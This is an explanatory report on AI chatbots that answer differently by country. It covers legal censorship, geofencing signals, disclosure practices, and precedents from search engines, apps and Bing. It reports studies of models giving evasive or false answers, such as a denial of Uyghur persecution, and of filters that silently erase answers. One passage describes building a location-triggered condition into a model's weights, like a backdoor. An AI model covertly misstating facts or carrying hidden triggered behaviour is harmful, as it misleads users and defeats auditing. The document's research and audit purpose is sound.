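# AI Services That Answer Differently by Country: Local Law, Geofencing and Disclosure

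## What it means for an AI service to behave differently by country

Some AI services give different answers or offer different functions depending on the user's country, usually for legal reasons. A chatbot on the open internet reaches people in Germany, Thailand and Illinois at once, and those places have different rules about what it may produce. The company that runs it can follow the strictest rule everywhere, follow each rule only where it applies, or stay out of some markets. A service shows jurisdiction-conditional behaviour when its answers, functions or availability depend on which jurisdiction's law the company thinks applies to the user. That law may come from a country or a state within one, and both democracies and dictatorships pass such laws.

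Two people, one in Bangkok and one in London, might ask the same chatbot in English for a protest leaflet criticising the King of Thailand. Thailand enforces a lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the monarch a crime. People in Britain can criticise their own king without that risk. The person in London may get the leaflet. For the person in Bangkok, the chatbot may not open, or it may open without its poster-making tool, refuse the request, or write a leaflet so mild that it contains no criticism. Or both people may get the leaflet, because the company never made a rule about Thailand, or both may be refused, because the restriction is in a part of the system where nobody can limit it to users in Thailand.

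### The model and the service around it

A chatbot is a language model plus a lot of ordinary software. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer has adjusted by training on text until the model can answer questions. Users interact with the service, which has several layers, most of which can vary by country without changing the model.

What a model learns in training stays in its weights wherever it is used, including both rules the developer meant to teach and habits nobody chose. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training on text that state censors have already filtered, which may make the model less likely to reflect the views that censors routinely remove. The model can show this bias without any information about where the user is.

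The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company places ahead of the user's question, usually out of sight. The company could include a sentence about Thai law only for Thai users. Many services also run a web search and pass the results to the model, so different pages can produce a different answer. Filters are separate programs. An input filter checks the question before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer while the model is writing it or afterward.

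The filters can remove an answer that the model has already written. In March 2025 Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, decrypted the traffic between their own browser and five Chinese chatbots. They asked Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, who the leader of China was. The model's answer, which named Xi Jinping, reached the researchers' computer in full, but the page then replaced it with an error message about inappropriate content. Anyone who saw only the screen would have concluded that the model could not or would not answer.

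The number of layers a person encounters depends on how they reach the model. A consumer app or website has all of them. An API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' programs send text to a model and receive its reply, usually has fewer. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit of seven models, cautions that providers may still add instructions or filters that API customers cannot see, so a test through an API describes the deployed service and not the weights alone. With downloadable weights, often called open weights, the user runs the model on their own machine, without the company's system prompt, search or filters.

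Differences between a service's app and its API can be mistaken for differences between countries. On ChatGPT's website, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a user appears to see an answer only if the model produces one and a separate moderation filter does not flag it. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini through both the website and the API, all from California within one week of October 2025. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, marked 18% of the web answers as moderated for each product, against 13% of the API answers for ChatGPT and 9% for Gemini. A separate classifier flagged 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers. These results are too far apart to establish the size of the effect, but both methods found more moderation on the web. A researcher who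 tested Germany through the app and India through the API could find a similar difference and wrongly attribute it to the country.

Downloading a model and running it on your own hardware does not always remove its restrictions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They found that R1's censorship-like behaviour persisted across languages and carried over to models trained to imitate its outputs, a process called distillation. This suggests that the behaviour comes at least partly from training, not only from a filter on the company's servers.

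*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the *Dual Standards* team, compared DeepSeek's V3 model on the researchers' own servers with the version the company hosts. Evasive or partial answers made up 23.2% of replies from the local copy and 26.8% from the hosted one, though the paper's abstract reports the higher rate for the local copy. Most of the behaviour appeared in both versions. A downloaded model also receives no location unless someone supplies one. When the same researchers added a location to their prompts for Qwen 2.5, another downloadable model, its moderation rate did not change significantly.

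### Four outcomes

The bluntest difference is that a service is unavailable in some countries. The *Ba Sing Se* study tested eight commercial models using VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else, to simulate access from twelve countries. OpenAI's models were unavailable in China, Cuba, Iran and Russia, Google's in Cuba, Iran and Russia, and Anthropic's and xAI's in China, Cuba and Iran. Only DeepSeek's worked in all twelve. Where a model was unavailable, the connection went through but returned a message that the company did not serve the country, so a user would at least know what had happened.

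A company can also keep the service open and switch off a feature. Scribner (2026) gives examples from the United States in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*. Illinois bars AI from providing mental-health treatment independently, and Nevada prohibits systems designed to provide professional mental-health care, so a chatbot may be allowed to do something in one state but not in another. In September 2026, Florida asked a court to order OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and limit its human-like features while the state's lawsuit proceeds. Scribner notes that if the court agrees, OpenAI could change the product nationwide or only in Florida.

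In the remaining cases, the service and the feature are both available, but the answer differs by country. Hard moderation is an outright refusal or an error message. Soft moderation is an answer that evades, omits, dilutes or misstates without refusing. When Lipphardt and colleagues asked Qwen 3, running on their own servers, about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, it replied that the Chinese government had always pursued a policy of religious freedom. Nothing in a fluent, false answer like this shows that it is restricted, so it does not prompt the user to look elsewhere as a refusal would.

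Researchers define soft moderation differently, so the percentages they report for it depend on the definition. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which uses the terms hard and soft "censorship", limits the soft kind to the silent omission of a viewpoint. Lipphardt and colleagues include referrals to mental-health helplines, ethical objections and long disclaimers. Their classifier counted as moderated a Gemini reply that disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society and explained why. A high rate on that definition may reflect ordinary caution or disagreement, without any government involvement.

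### User location, prompt language and subject country

Reports about AI and national borders often confuse three things, each of which can change an answer on its own. User location is where the user is, or the location the service assigns to them. Prompt language is the language they write in. The subject country is the country the question is about. In the leaflet example, only user location changed, since both people wrote in English and asked about Thailand.

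Lipphardt and colleagues came close to that design with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a set of statements about German politics, sent in the same range of languages from each country. The share of moderated answers was over 50% from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. This large spread is hard to explain by law, because the country most likely to have a legal interest in statements about German politics is Germany, and its share was in the middle. Some of the spread may be noise, since up to half of the statements came from a random draw and the researchers did not repeat each question to average out chance variation in the model's replies. A difference by location is therefore evidence that something varies with place, but it does not show that anyone wrote a rule.

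Sometimes a service behaves the same way in different countries because a restriction written for one territory also affects users outside it. This is called spillover. Ablove and colleagues also tried the five Chinese chatbots from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and found the same blocking at the input stage in all three, although the filters exist to satisfy Chinese law. None of the three test sites was in mainland China, so the comparison does not show whether users there face further restrictions.

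*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) examined how Microsoft's Copilot moderated questions about elections in different languages. It found the most moderation in English, and less in German than in Polish or Spanish. An EU citizen could therefore get a different response to the same question by switching languages, without changing location. The strictest language isn't always the one a reader would expect. In tests by Ablove and colleagues, Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English but answered them fully more often than not in Chinese.

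The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Facebook's owner, Meta, varied only the subject country in its study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It sent every request in English from an Australian internet address and asked for each protest flyer five times. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced all five flyers against King Charles but refused four of the five against the King of Thailand. One of those refusals cited lèse-majesté law, which does not bind someone in Australia. This looks like spillover again, though the Board says it cannot determine the cause and warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of its behaviour. The Board tested models through APIs, with the cloud providers' optional safety filters off, and did not set out to measure the effect of user location, so the result does not show what a person in Bangkok would get from the Gemini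 app.

Even careful researchers confuse language with location. The abstract of *Ba Sing Se* gives soft moderation in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu ones as an example of "geographic variation", but those figures compare languages, averaged over every location the team used. The researchers suggest that the Zulu rate may be higher because models have seen little Zulu text. If so, a Zulu speaker would have the same trouble in Berlin as in Durban. Language is also a poor stand-in for location because Spanish is spoken across some twenty legal systems, and a Thai student in Manchester might type in Thai or English.

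### Legal compliance and ordinary localisation

Many differences between countries are harmless, and users expect them. Ordinary localisation fits the same help to a different place, for example by writing "colour" in Britain and "color" in America, quoting prices in the local currency and giving the right emergency number. Legal compliance here means withholding, adding or altering something because a law requires it. The Bangkok user who gets no leaflet, for example, misses out on help that the service was able to give.

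A service's answers may differ by country because it is reporting local law or because local law restricts what it can say. In both cases the answer depends on the user's location and the wording changes, so neither fact is enough to tell them apart. A question about how much notice a landlord must give has one correct answer in Illinois and another in Germany, and a service that gives each user the correct one is reporting the law, not being restricted by it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localisation may affect language or tone but may not change the facts presented or the balance between them.

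That distinction is sensible, but some cases fit both sides of it. Suppose a chatbot in Illinois answers a distressed user by suggesting a licensed therapist. This could be ordinary local advice, the effect of the Illinois restriction, or both, and the wording could be the same in each case. School material can also be hard to classify. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. In arithmetic that is plainly localisation, but a history curriculum also involves choices about what to include and how to balance it, which a reader in another country might dispute.

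A difference between countries still needs explaining after someone has traced it to user location. One question is whether the company is carrying out a policy it has disclosed, or whether the system shows state loyalty, a disposition to advance a state's interests beyond what any applicable rule requires. The other is whether users can tell which version they have. The person in Bangkok who gets a refusal or a strangely bland leaflet cannot see what the person in London received.

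## Earlier practice in search engines, social media, messaging and app stores

Companies were adapting their services to national laws long before AI chatbots. A search engine may leave out a website in one country, and a phone may hide a flag emoji in another. To do this, the company needs a location signal (evidence of where the user is), and it has to decide what to withhold and whether to tell the user. Companies have made those choices very differently since 2006, and researchers have checked several of the results.

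### Google.cn, 2006 to 2010

Before 2006, people in China used a Chinese-language version of Google.com that ran on servers abroad. Schrage (2006), in *Testimony of Google Inc*, told a US House committee on the company's behalf that the site was unreachable about 10% of the time. Its pages took on average more than seven times as long to download as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Schrage attributed this mainly to filtering by the Chinese companies that carry internet traffic across the border. Google could avoid this filtering by putting servers inside China, but that required a licence, and licence holders had to remove links to content that was illegal there.

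Google took the licence and opened Google.cn in January 2006. McLaughlin (2006) admitted in *Google in China*, a post on the company's blog, that filtering compromised Google's mission, but argued that offering no search to a fifth of the world's people compromised it far more. Google also had a commercial motive. Baidu's share of Chinese search had risen from 2.5% to 46% in two years, and Schrage said Google wanted to be in a market where its rivals already were.

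Google's case for entering China depended on censoring little, and it estimated that fewer than 2% of Chinese queries would lead to a page with results removed. It promised to tell users whenever that happened, to keep the unfiltered Google.com available, and not to host Gmail or its blogging service in China. Human Rights Watch doubted Google's account of how hard Google.com was to reach from China. One of its researchers had run hundreds of tests in Beijing and Shanghai in November 2005 without having as much trouble as Google described.

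A geofence is a technical rule that applies a restriction only to users whom the service places in a given territory. Google's geofence for China depended largely on which web address people used. Nart Villeneuve (2006) reported in *Google.cn Filtering* that Google sent visitors from China to google.cn by default. Those who chose the Chinese-language page at google.com avoided google.cn's filter but were still subject to China's filtering at the border. On google.cn, a search limited to news.bbc.co.uk returned only a notice that Google had removed results to comply with local law. In another test, both versions of Google gave a count of three results, but google.cn listed only two. The missing page's URL contained the address of the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper associated with the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

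According to Human Rights Watch, Google's staff compiled the list of sites to remove by testing which words and addresses Chinese internet providers were blocking. Chinese officials did not supply the list. Forbes (2008) later described a study in which Villeneuve compared search engines in China and found that they removed different sites. Google at times blocked the BBC, which Yahoo allowed, and Microsoft removed the Chinese Wikipedia, which even Baidu listed. Ron Deibert, who directed the project behind the study, warned a US commission that companies left to guess might remove more than the government was blocking. Such a company is following a law, but it cannot cite a published rule for each removal.

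Google's notices that results had been removed were fairly reliable. Between May and August 2006, Human Rights Watch searched for 25 websites and 25 keywords on four search engines, using connections in both China and the United States to separate the companies' filtering from the government's. Google.cn had removed eight of the websites and gave a notice for each, as well as for every keyword except Microsoft, Dalian and Paris. Microsoft's MSN search usually gave notice too, but a search for "Tiananmen massacre" produced only a message that there were no results. From late July, Yahoo China put the same line about possible removals on every results page, so users could not tell a filtered page from a complete one. Baidu gave no notice.

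Google told its users in China less about missing search results than it told users in France and Germany. The French and German notices gave the number of missing results and linked to details of the legal request in Chilling Effects, a public archive. The Chinese notice referred only in general terms to local laws, regulations and policies.

Someone interested in politics would have seen that notice often. *According to Local Laws and Corporate Policies*, a study of Google.cn in May 2008, used only keywords about Falun Gong and Tibet and found filtering in 81% of searches. This is compatible with Google's 2% estimate because that estimate covered all queries, most of them for things like local news, weather and games. An average over all queries is a poor guide to how often a search engine or chatbot filters the subjects a government cares about.

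Google stopped filtering its search results in China on 22 March 2010. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) cited a cyberattack from China on Google and more than twenty other American companies, and evidence that outsiders had been accessing the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. It also cited new limits on speech, including the blocking of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Google began redirecting visitors to an uncensored service in Hong Kong, which it described as entirely legal. Chinese officials then threatened to revoke its licence, and in June Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010). Google later planned another search engine that would follow Chinese law, but shelved it after criticism inside and outside the company,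 according to Vice in 2022.

### Twitter's country labels and the Lumen archive

Google could treat countries differently because it ran a separate site for each. Twitter had one network for everyone, so removing a post for one government removed it for all users. In January 2012, Twitter announced that it could now withhold content in one country "while keeping it available in the rest of the world" (quoted in *Twitter Announces Censorship on Country-to-Country Basis*, Zhang, 2012). It gave the French and German bans on pro-Nazi content as examples. Twitter first used the power that October, when it blocked a neo-Nazi account at the request of German authorities, according to *Mind Your Tweets* (Moran, 2012).

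Twitter's *Country Withheld Content* explained that a greyed-out tweet or account meant the company was withholding it in the reader's country. The notice appeared where the content would have been. Twitter determined the country from the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection and gives a rough idea of where it is. Its help page also had a section for users it had placed in the wrong country.

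Twitter (2012) also promised to try to inform the affected user and to share the demands it received with Chilling Effects, an archive that Google already used and that was later renamed Lumen. A reader in Germany could see from the label that something was missing, but someone in Brazil would never see the label and could learn of the restriction only by looking up the demand in the archive.

The EFF, an American digital-rights group, defended the system as the "least terrible option", since governments often block a whole platform when the company refuses outright. It expected Twitter to obey court orders only from the few countries where the company had significant assets or employees, which it named as the United Kingdom, Ireland, Japan and Germany. But it also warned that a tool for withholding content country by country would attract demands to use it. That objection applies to any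 geofence, however well labelled, because the company can no longer object to a government that removal would affect the whole world. Courts have since disagreed about when a removal in one country is enough.

Twitter, now called X, still withholds posts and accounts by country, but in April 2023 it stopped sending Lumen copies of the demands it receives. Users can still see from the label that something is missing, but outsiders are much less able to check the demand behind it.

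### WeChat's two systems

WeChat, the chat app of the Chinese company Tencent, bases its restrictions on the user's account, not their current location. *One App, Two Systems* (2016), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, established this by experiment. The researchers registered two accounts with mainland Chinese phone numbers, one with a Canadian number and one with an American number. WeChat keeps its list of banned words on Tencent's servers, not on the phone as some Chinese chat apps do, so researchers can't extract it and have to send messages to see which ones arrive. The team tested 26,821 keywords taken from other apps.

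In group chats, 174 of the keywords stopped a message from a China-registered account. This is a minimum, because the tests could detect only words already in the sample. Nearly half of the 174 triggered blocking only in combination. "June 4", "student" and "democracy movement" each got through alone, but a message containing all three was blocked, even if it only mentioned a birthday, a course of study and a book. In one-to-one chats, "Falun Gong" was the only blocked term in June 2016, and by August it was no longer blocked. Tencent also changed its list in response to the news. In September 2016 it blocked a phrase from a summit speech in which Xi Jinping mistakenly said "loosen clothing" instead of "be lenient to farmers".

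WeChat's filter still applied in the one-to-one tests, which ran on Canadian networks, and linking the account to a foreign number later did not remove it. A student in Toronto or someone who had emigrated years ago therefore remained under the Chinese rules if they had signed up with a mainland number. The Japanese app LINE also filtered accounts with mainland numbers, but stopped if the user switched to a number from elsewhere. Citizen Lab could not tell why WeChat kept the filter on, but suggested three possible reasons: a programming oversight, a wish to keep Chinese users' payment features working abroad, or a deliberate decision to keep filtering those users.

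Tencent may once have filtered messages by the user's network rather than the account's phone number. In May 2013 Citizen Lab found that an American account could not send "Falun Gong" from a Chinese network but could from an American one. By December 2013 messages from an account with a mainland Chinese number were being filtered in Canada. A test that varied only the network could have missed this later rule, though it would have found the one in place in May.

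WeChat also became less open about its filtering. In 2013, it showed senders of blocked messages a warning that mentioned "local laws, regulations, and policies". By 2016, it blocked messages without a warning, so neither person would know unless they compared their chat histories. WeChat did warn users about blocked web links, but not always accurately. Citizen Lab tested a million popular websites and found 41 that WeChat blocked only for China-registered accounts. About three-quarters were gambling sites and a fifth were news and media, but the web version showed the same warning about malicious or fraudulent content for every blocked page.

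Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) described the same rule, by which an account registered with a mainland Chinese number stayed under the Chinese terms of service even if the user later changed numbers. It also found that WeChat analysed messages between foreign accounts for politically sensitive content. WeChat did not censor these messages, but it used what it found to build up the filter for Chinese users, without the foreign users' knowledge.

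### Apple's app stores and the Taiwan flag

Apple runs a separate App Store for each country, and customers see the one that matches their account's country. Apple can withdraw an app from one country without changing the app. In July 2017 it removed VPN apps from the Chinese store, citing rules that require VPN providers to have a government licence. In August 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, it removed more than a hundred apps that offered services like ChatGPT.

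In both cases Apple notified the developers, some of whom published the notices, but customers who searched the Chinese store simply did not find the app. Removing a VPN app also takes away a way to get around other geofences. Apple still removes apps in particular countries when governments ask, and it publishes yearly totals, but customers can't tell from a total which apps are missing.

Apple's block on the Taiwan flag emoji is a much smaller restriction, but Apple built it into the phone's operating system. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and since at least 2017 Apple devices in mainland China have been unable to display the emoji. A person who receives one sees an empty box, according to *Chinese iPhones Won't Show This Emoji* by Emojipedia, an emoji reference site. Many phones show the same box for an emoji that is too new for them, so the restriction looks like a technical fault.

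Fortune (2018) reported that the security researcher Patrick Wardle had examined Apple's code to find out why a friend's phone crashed when it handled the Taiwanese flag emoji. He found that the operating system blocked the emoji if the device's region or language setting was China. The block affected WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger as well as Apple's own messages, although neither app's developer had chosen it. A chatbot company that relies on another company's operating system or cloud filter could inherit a restriction in the same way.

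In 2019 Apple extended a milder version to Hong Kong and Macau. It removed the Taiwanese flag from the emoji keyboard, but the flag still displayed normally, and users could still enter it by typing "Taiwan" and choosing it from the suggestions (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). Emojipedia's *Apple Hides Taiwan Flag in Hong Kong* attributed the change to the phone's region setting, which anyone can alter. People elsewhere could make the flag disappear by setting their phones to Hong Kong or Macau, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple pulls Taiwanese flag emoji from iPhones in Hong Kong* (2019).

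For mainland China, the signal is harder to change. In April 2024, Emojipedia's entry for the flag listed a region setting of mainland China and an iPhone model made for the Chinese market as separate triggers. Someone who buys a phone in Shanghai and moves to Berlin can change the setting but not the model. The availability of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, has also depended partly on where the customer bought the device.

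### Bing's suggestions in North America

Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) investigated whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, withheld the names of people who are sensitive in China from its autosuggestions, both inside and outside the country. Autosuggestions are the phrases that appear under the search box while a person types. Bing has censored its results in China since 2009. Its suggestions varied with region setting, language setting and IP address, so the researchers tested several combinations from Toronto and from Shaoxing, a city in eastern China.

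The researchers began with every person whose Wikipedia article had at least 1,000 views in September 2021, a total of 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters. During one week of December 2021, they typed three versions of each name into Bing: the name without its last letter, the full name, and the full name followed by a space. If none of them produced a suggestion containing the name, Bing might have been censoring it, or too few people might have searched for it. The researchers therefore counted a name as censored only if Microsoft's own data also showed at least 35 searches for it in that region over six months.

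With Bing set to the United States and English, 32 names in Chinese characters met that standard for censorship, and 30 of them belonged to people who are politically sensitive in China. Among 120 randomly drawn uncensored names, only 11 belonged to such people. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 3 in 10^20. The resulting figure of 93.8% is the share of censored names that were political, but Vice reported it as the share of political names that Bing censored, which would be a much larger claim.

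Most of the 641 censored names in English letters belonged to people connected with pornography or erotic work, and others, such as Dick Cheney and Dick Van Dyke, were caught by crude filters. Only 11 were politically sensitive in China, too few for a conclusive comparison with the random sample. The researchers then looked only at names in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Roman letters, to allow for the possibility that Bing was simply bad at suggesting them. All eight censored pinyin names were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of 120 uncensored ones, a difference with about a one in a million probability of occurring by chance.

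In a later test, on 18 May 2022, the team typed in all 366 dates of the year as words. With the American settings, "june fourth", the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, was the only one for which Bing offered no suggestions. The restriction also appeared in the Windows Start menu and Microsoft's Edge browser. It appeared in DuckDuckGo too, a search engine that has no business in China, because DuckDuckGo takes suggestions from Bing.

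Microsoft told Vice that it had fixed a technical error affecting "a small number of users", that it could not reproduce the other examples, and that a missing suggestion does not prove a block. The last point is true of any single name but does not explain the pattern across names. The test of dates took place the day after Microsoft replied to the researchers, so some of the pattern remained after any fix Microsoft had made by then.

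Citizen Lab did not conclude that Microsoft had meant to censor Americans, and the cause remains unknown. The censored names changed over time, which looks more like a fault in a complicated system than a fixed policy. When the researchers compared 41 combinations of region and language, Bing's American suggestions closely resembled those from its Chinese versions, so the two may have shared data. Searches that Chinese users could not or would not make might then have affected suggestions in America. But that would not explain why Xi Jinping's name was missing, since people in China have no reason to avoid searching for their president. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found that Bing's censorship in China exceeded that of its Chinese competitors in many ways.

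The researchers doubted that a company could reliably run censored and uncensored services on one platform, and suggested that Microsoft either stop censoring in China or separate its Chinese search engine completely. They had seen censorship spread beyond mainland China in a similar way at Apple, which applied mainland Chinese political filters to product engravings in Taiwan and Hong Kong, although no written law required it. After Citizen Lab's first report, Apple stopped applying them in Taiwan but not in Hong Kong.

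### The designs compared

| Service | Location signal | Restriction | Notice to the user | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google.cn | Web address, with a default redirect from China | Websites and pages missing from results | Yes, on affected results pages | None found on Google.com |
| Twitter | IP address | Posts and accounts | Yes, in place of the content | None intended; other countries still see the content |
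| WeChat | Phone number at registration | Messages and web links | None for messages since 2016; sometimes misleading for links | Follows users abroad; uses foreign accounts' messages to build the filter |
| App Store | Country of the account | Whole apps | To developers, not customers | Follows the account abroad |
| Taiwan flag | Region setting or device model | One emoji | None | Follows Chinese-model phones abroad |
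| Bing suggestions | Region, language and IP address | Names and phrases | None | Reached the United States and Canada |

People found most of these restrictions by checking results against a list. Villeneuve could search for a known website on google.cn, and Citizen Lab could check which names from Wikipedia Bing never suggested. Omissions on Bing were already easy to miss, because a person who typed "xi" still saw eight suggestions and might not notice that none was Xi Jinping. Omissions are even harder to find in a chatbot's answers, because it composes each one from scratch and there is no full list of what the answer should contain.

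## How a service makes its answers depend on the country

To give different answers in different countries, a chatbot service has to assign each user to a country and then adjust its answers to match. Either step can fail on its own. A service might correctly place someone in Thailand but use a filter that misses most of what Thai law forbids, or it might correctly apply Thai rules to someone who left the country ten years ago.

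### Deciding where the user is

A company has to infer whose law applies to a user from location signals, because it cannot look this up. Each signal records a slightly different thing, such as where a connection reaches the public internet or which market a manufacturer built a phone for. The last column of the table uses the example of a Bangkok resident who spends a week in London.

| Signal | What it records | How it goes wrong | Where the visitor seems to be |
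|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The internet connection in use | VPNs and company networks can bring traffic out in another country, and the databases that match addresses to places contain mistakes | Britain on hotel Wi-Fi, often Thailand on a roaming Thai SIM |
| Account region | The country chosen at sign-up | People move and never update it, or choose another country to get its apps | Thailand |
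| Billing address | The address attached to a payment method | Many free users have none, and emigrants keep old bank cards | Thailand |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | People keep a number for years after leaving | Thailand |
| SIM card | The country of the mobile operator | Most laptops have none, and a phone can hold two | Thailand |
| Device model | The market the phone was made for | People import phones and buy them second-hand | Thailand |
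| GPS | The phone's physical position | It needs the user's permission, works badly indoors, and software can fake it | Britain |

Only GPS and the IP address reflect where the traveller is, and the IP address does so unreliably. A roaming phone often sends its data through its home operator, so the visitor may appear to be in Thailand until she joins the hotel Wi-Fi. If the service relies on IP addresses alone, she could get different answers to the same question before and after joining the Wi-Fi.

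Companies can combine signals, and how they do so determines which users get the wrong rules. If one Thai signal is enough to trigger the restrictions, the service will restrict emigrants and anyone with a second-hand Thai phone. If every signal has to agree, a lifelong resident of Bangkok with a Singaporean bank card will get the unrestricted version. A company would probably prefer the first mistake if it is worried about fines in Thailand, and the second if it is worried about complaints from users abroad.

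Many Chinese services narrow down a user's country at sign-up by checking a phone number. According to Ablove and colleagues, they commonly text a code to the user and accept numbers from only a few countries, sometimes only mainland China, where a number is linked to its owner's identity card. That link makes the number harder to fake than an account region, but it also connects the user's questions to a named person. The researchers also found that Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, sent the user's country and IP address to servers in China. Doubao therefore had a location signal, but the finding doesn't show that it used the signal to choose answers.

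### A rule and two users

Suppose a company wants to block leaflets that insult the Thai king, but only in Thailand. A simplified version of its rule might look like this:

```
country = account_region
if country is unknown:
    country = country_of(ip_address)

if country is "Thailand":
    if thai_filter flags the question:
        show "This request isn't available in Thailand."
        stop
    add thai_instructions to system_prompt

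show model(system_prompt, question)
```

The Bangkok resident visiting London asks for the leaflet. Her account region is Thailand, so the service never checks her IP address. The filter flags her question, and she gets the message.

The second user is a British man who opened his account in Manchester and has worked in Bangkok for a year. His account region is the United Kingdom, so the Thai filter doesn't run and the model writes the leaflet. If the company had checked the IP address first, and both users were on local Wi-Fi, each would have got the opposite result, with no change to the filter or the model.

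The message that tells the user about the restriction is separate from the filter that enforces it. The company could delete the message or replace it with "Something went wrong", and the filter would still block the same questions.

Anyone at the company who can read this code can tell which users it affects. It is harder to tell what the filter catches or how closely the model follows the Thai instructions, and the difficulty depends on which layer of the service changes the answer.

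### From the question to the answer

The first way a service can act on the user's country is to send the request to a different model. This targets users as precisely as the location signal allows, but it doesn't target specific content, because the other model answers every request, including unrelated ones such as requests for recipes. Engineers can read the full routing rule and change it in minutes. An outsider may notice only a difference in style, unless the service discloses which model is answering. The rule is part of the company's software, so people who download the model do not get it.

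The other model might be a fine-tuned variant, a copy of the usual model that the company has trained further on the answers it wants for one country. OpenAI has reportedly worked on one for the United Arab Emirates. Fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies and can easily affect more or less than the developer intended. A variant trained to refuse insults to the king may also refuse a question about the royal budget, and may still write the insult if the request is worded unusually. Correcting this requires more training and testing. An auditor with both copies can ask them the same questions and compare the answers, but cannot find the rule in the weights. If the company publishes the variant, its restrictions apply to users in every country, because the routing rule that limited them to one country stays on the company's servers.

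A country-specific system prompt is much easier to change, because it is ordinary text. The service can use it to name the law and specify exactly what the model should leave out, and an auditor with the text can read it in a minute. But a model may follow an instruction in one conversation and not in the next.

An input filter can be a list of banned phrases, a small model that classifies questions, or both. A list matches exact wording and ignores meaning, so a law student asking about lèse-majesté might trigger the filter with the same phrase as a protester. The company can add a phrase to the list within minutes of a news story. Outsiders can test an input filter more easily than most other layers, because a fixed filter treats the same question the same way every time.

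If the service searches the web, it can also drop certain websites for users in one country, use a different search engine there, or stop when the results look sensitive. This mainly affects questions that depend on recent or sourced information, since the model may be able to answer others from its training. A list of sources beside the answer shows the reader some of what the search found, but not what the service removed.

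The output filter can catch a forbidden answer to a harmless question, which an input filter cannot. It checks the text while the user is waiting, so an answer sometimes appears on the screen and then vanishes. Companies can update search rules and output filters as quickly as input filters. A downloaded model comes without the filters, the search rules or the system prompt.

The condition could also be in the model's weights. A developer could train a model on pairs of examples to answer a question one way when the prompt mentions that the user is in Thailand and another way when it does not. This has the same structure as a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. It is the hardest version to audit, because a tester has to guess the trigger, and the hardest to correct, because the developer has to retrain the model. A downloaded copy would keep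 the condition but might never receive the trigger. Lipphardt and colleagues in effect looked for such a condition when they added locations to their prompts for Qwen 2.5, and they found no significant change. This is some evidence against such a condition in that model, but it covers only the locations, wording and questions they tried.

### Where five Chinese chatbots block

Ablove and colleagues examined blocking in five Chinese services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to choose 80 potentially sensitive questions, and prepared each one in English, Simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). They put all 240 versions to each service five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, for a total of 6,000 tests.

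A program typed each question into a new chat, with web search available, and saved what appeared on the page. The decrypted traffic showed whether the service had blocked the question when it was submitted, during the search or during the answer. The table gives the number of questions, out of 80, that each service blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Most common stage |
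|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | Input (89%) |

Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions and Doubao blocked 14. Both companies operate under the same Chinese regulations, so the law alone does not explain the thirteenfold difference. Some of the gap could come from refusals trained into the models, which these counts leave out. The experts picked the questions for their sensitivity, so the figures do not measure how often an ordinary user would run into a block.

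If the input filter in DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question once, it blocked it in all five runs. Qwen's filter blocked 33 of the 240 question versions. All four services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What does 'May 35th' mean?", which uses a coded reference to 4 June. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao blocked identical sets of questions in the two Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English, so these filters seem to depend on wording as well as topic.

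Baidu-Chat blocked only one question at the input stage. It stopped 38 times after displaying what it would search for but before returning any results. Kimi stopped 121 times after finishing its search, and Baidu-Chat did so 69 times. DeepSeek sometimes did too. By then the links had reached the researchers' computer, even if the page never displayed them.

Together, the five services' lists of most frequent search results contained 33 websites, seven of which were inaccessible in mainland China, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. The services could therefore retrieve pages that a reader in Shanghai cannot open directly. When the results included Wikipedia, DeepSeek blocked 28 of 33 answers, but Qwen blocked only 34 of 373.

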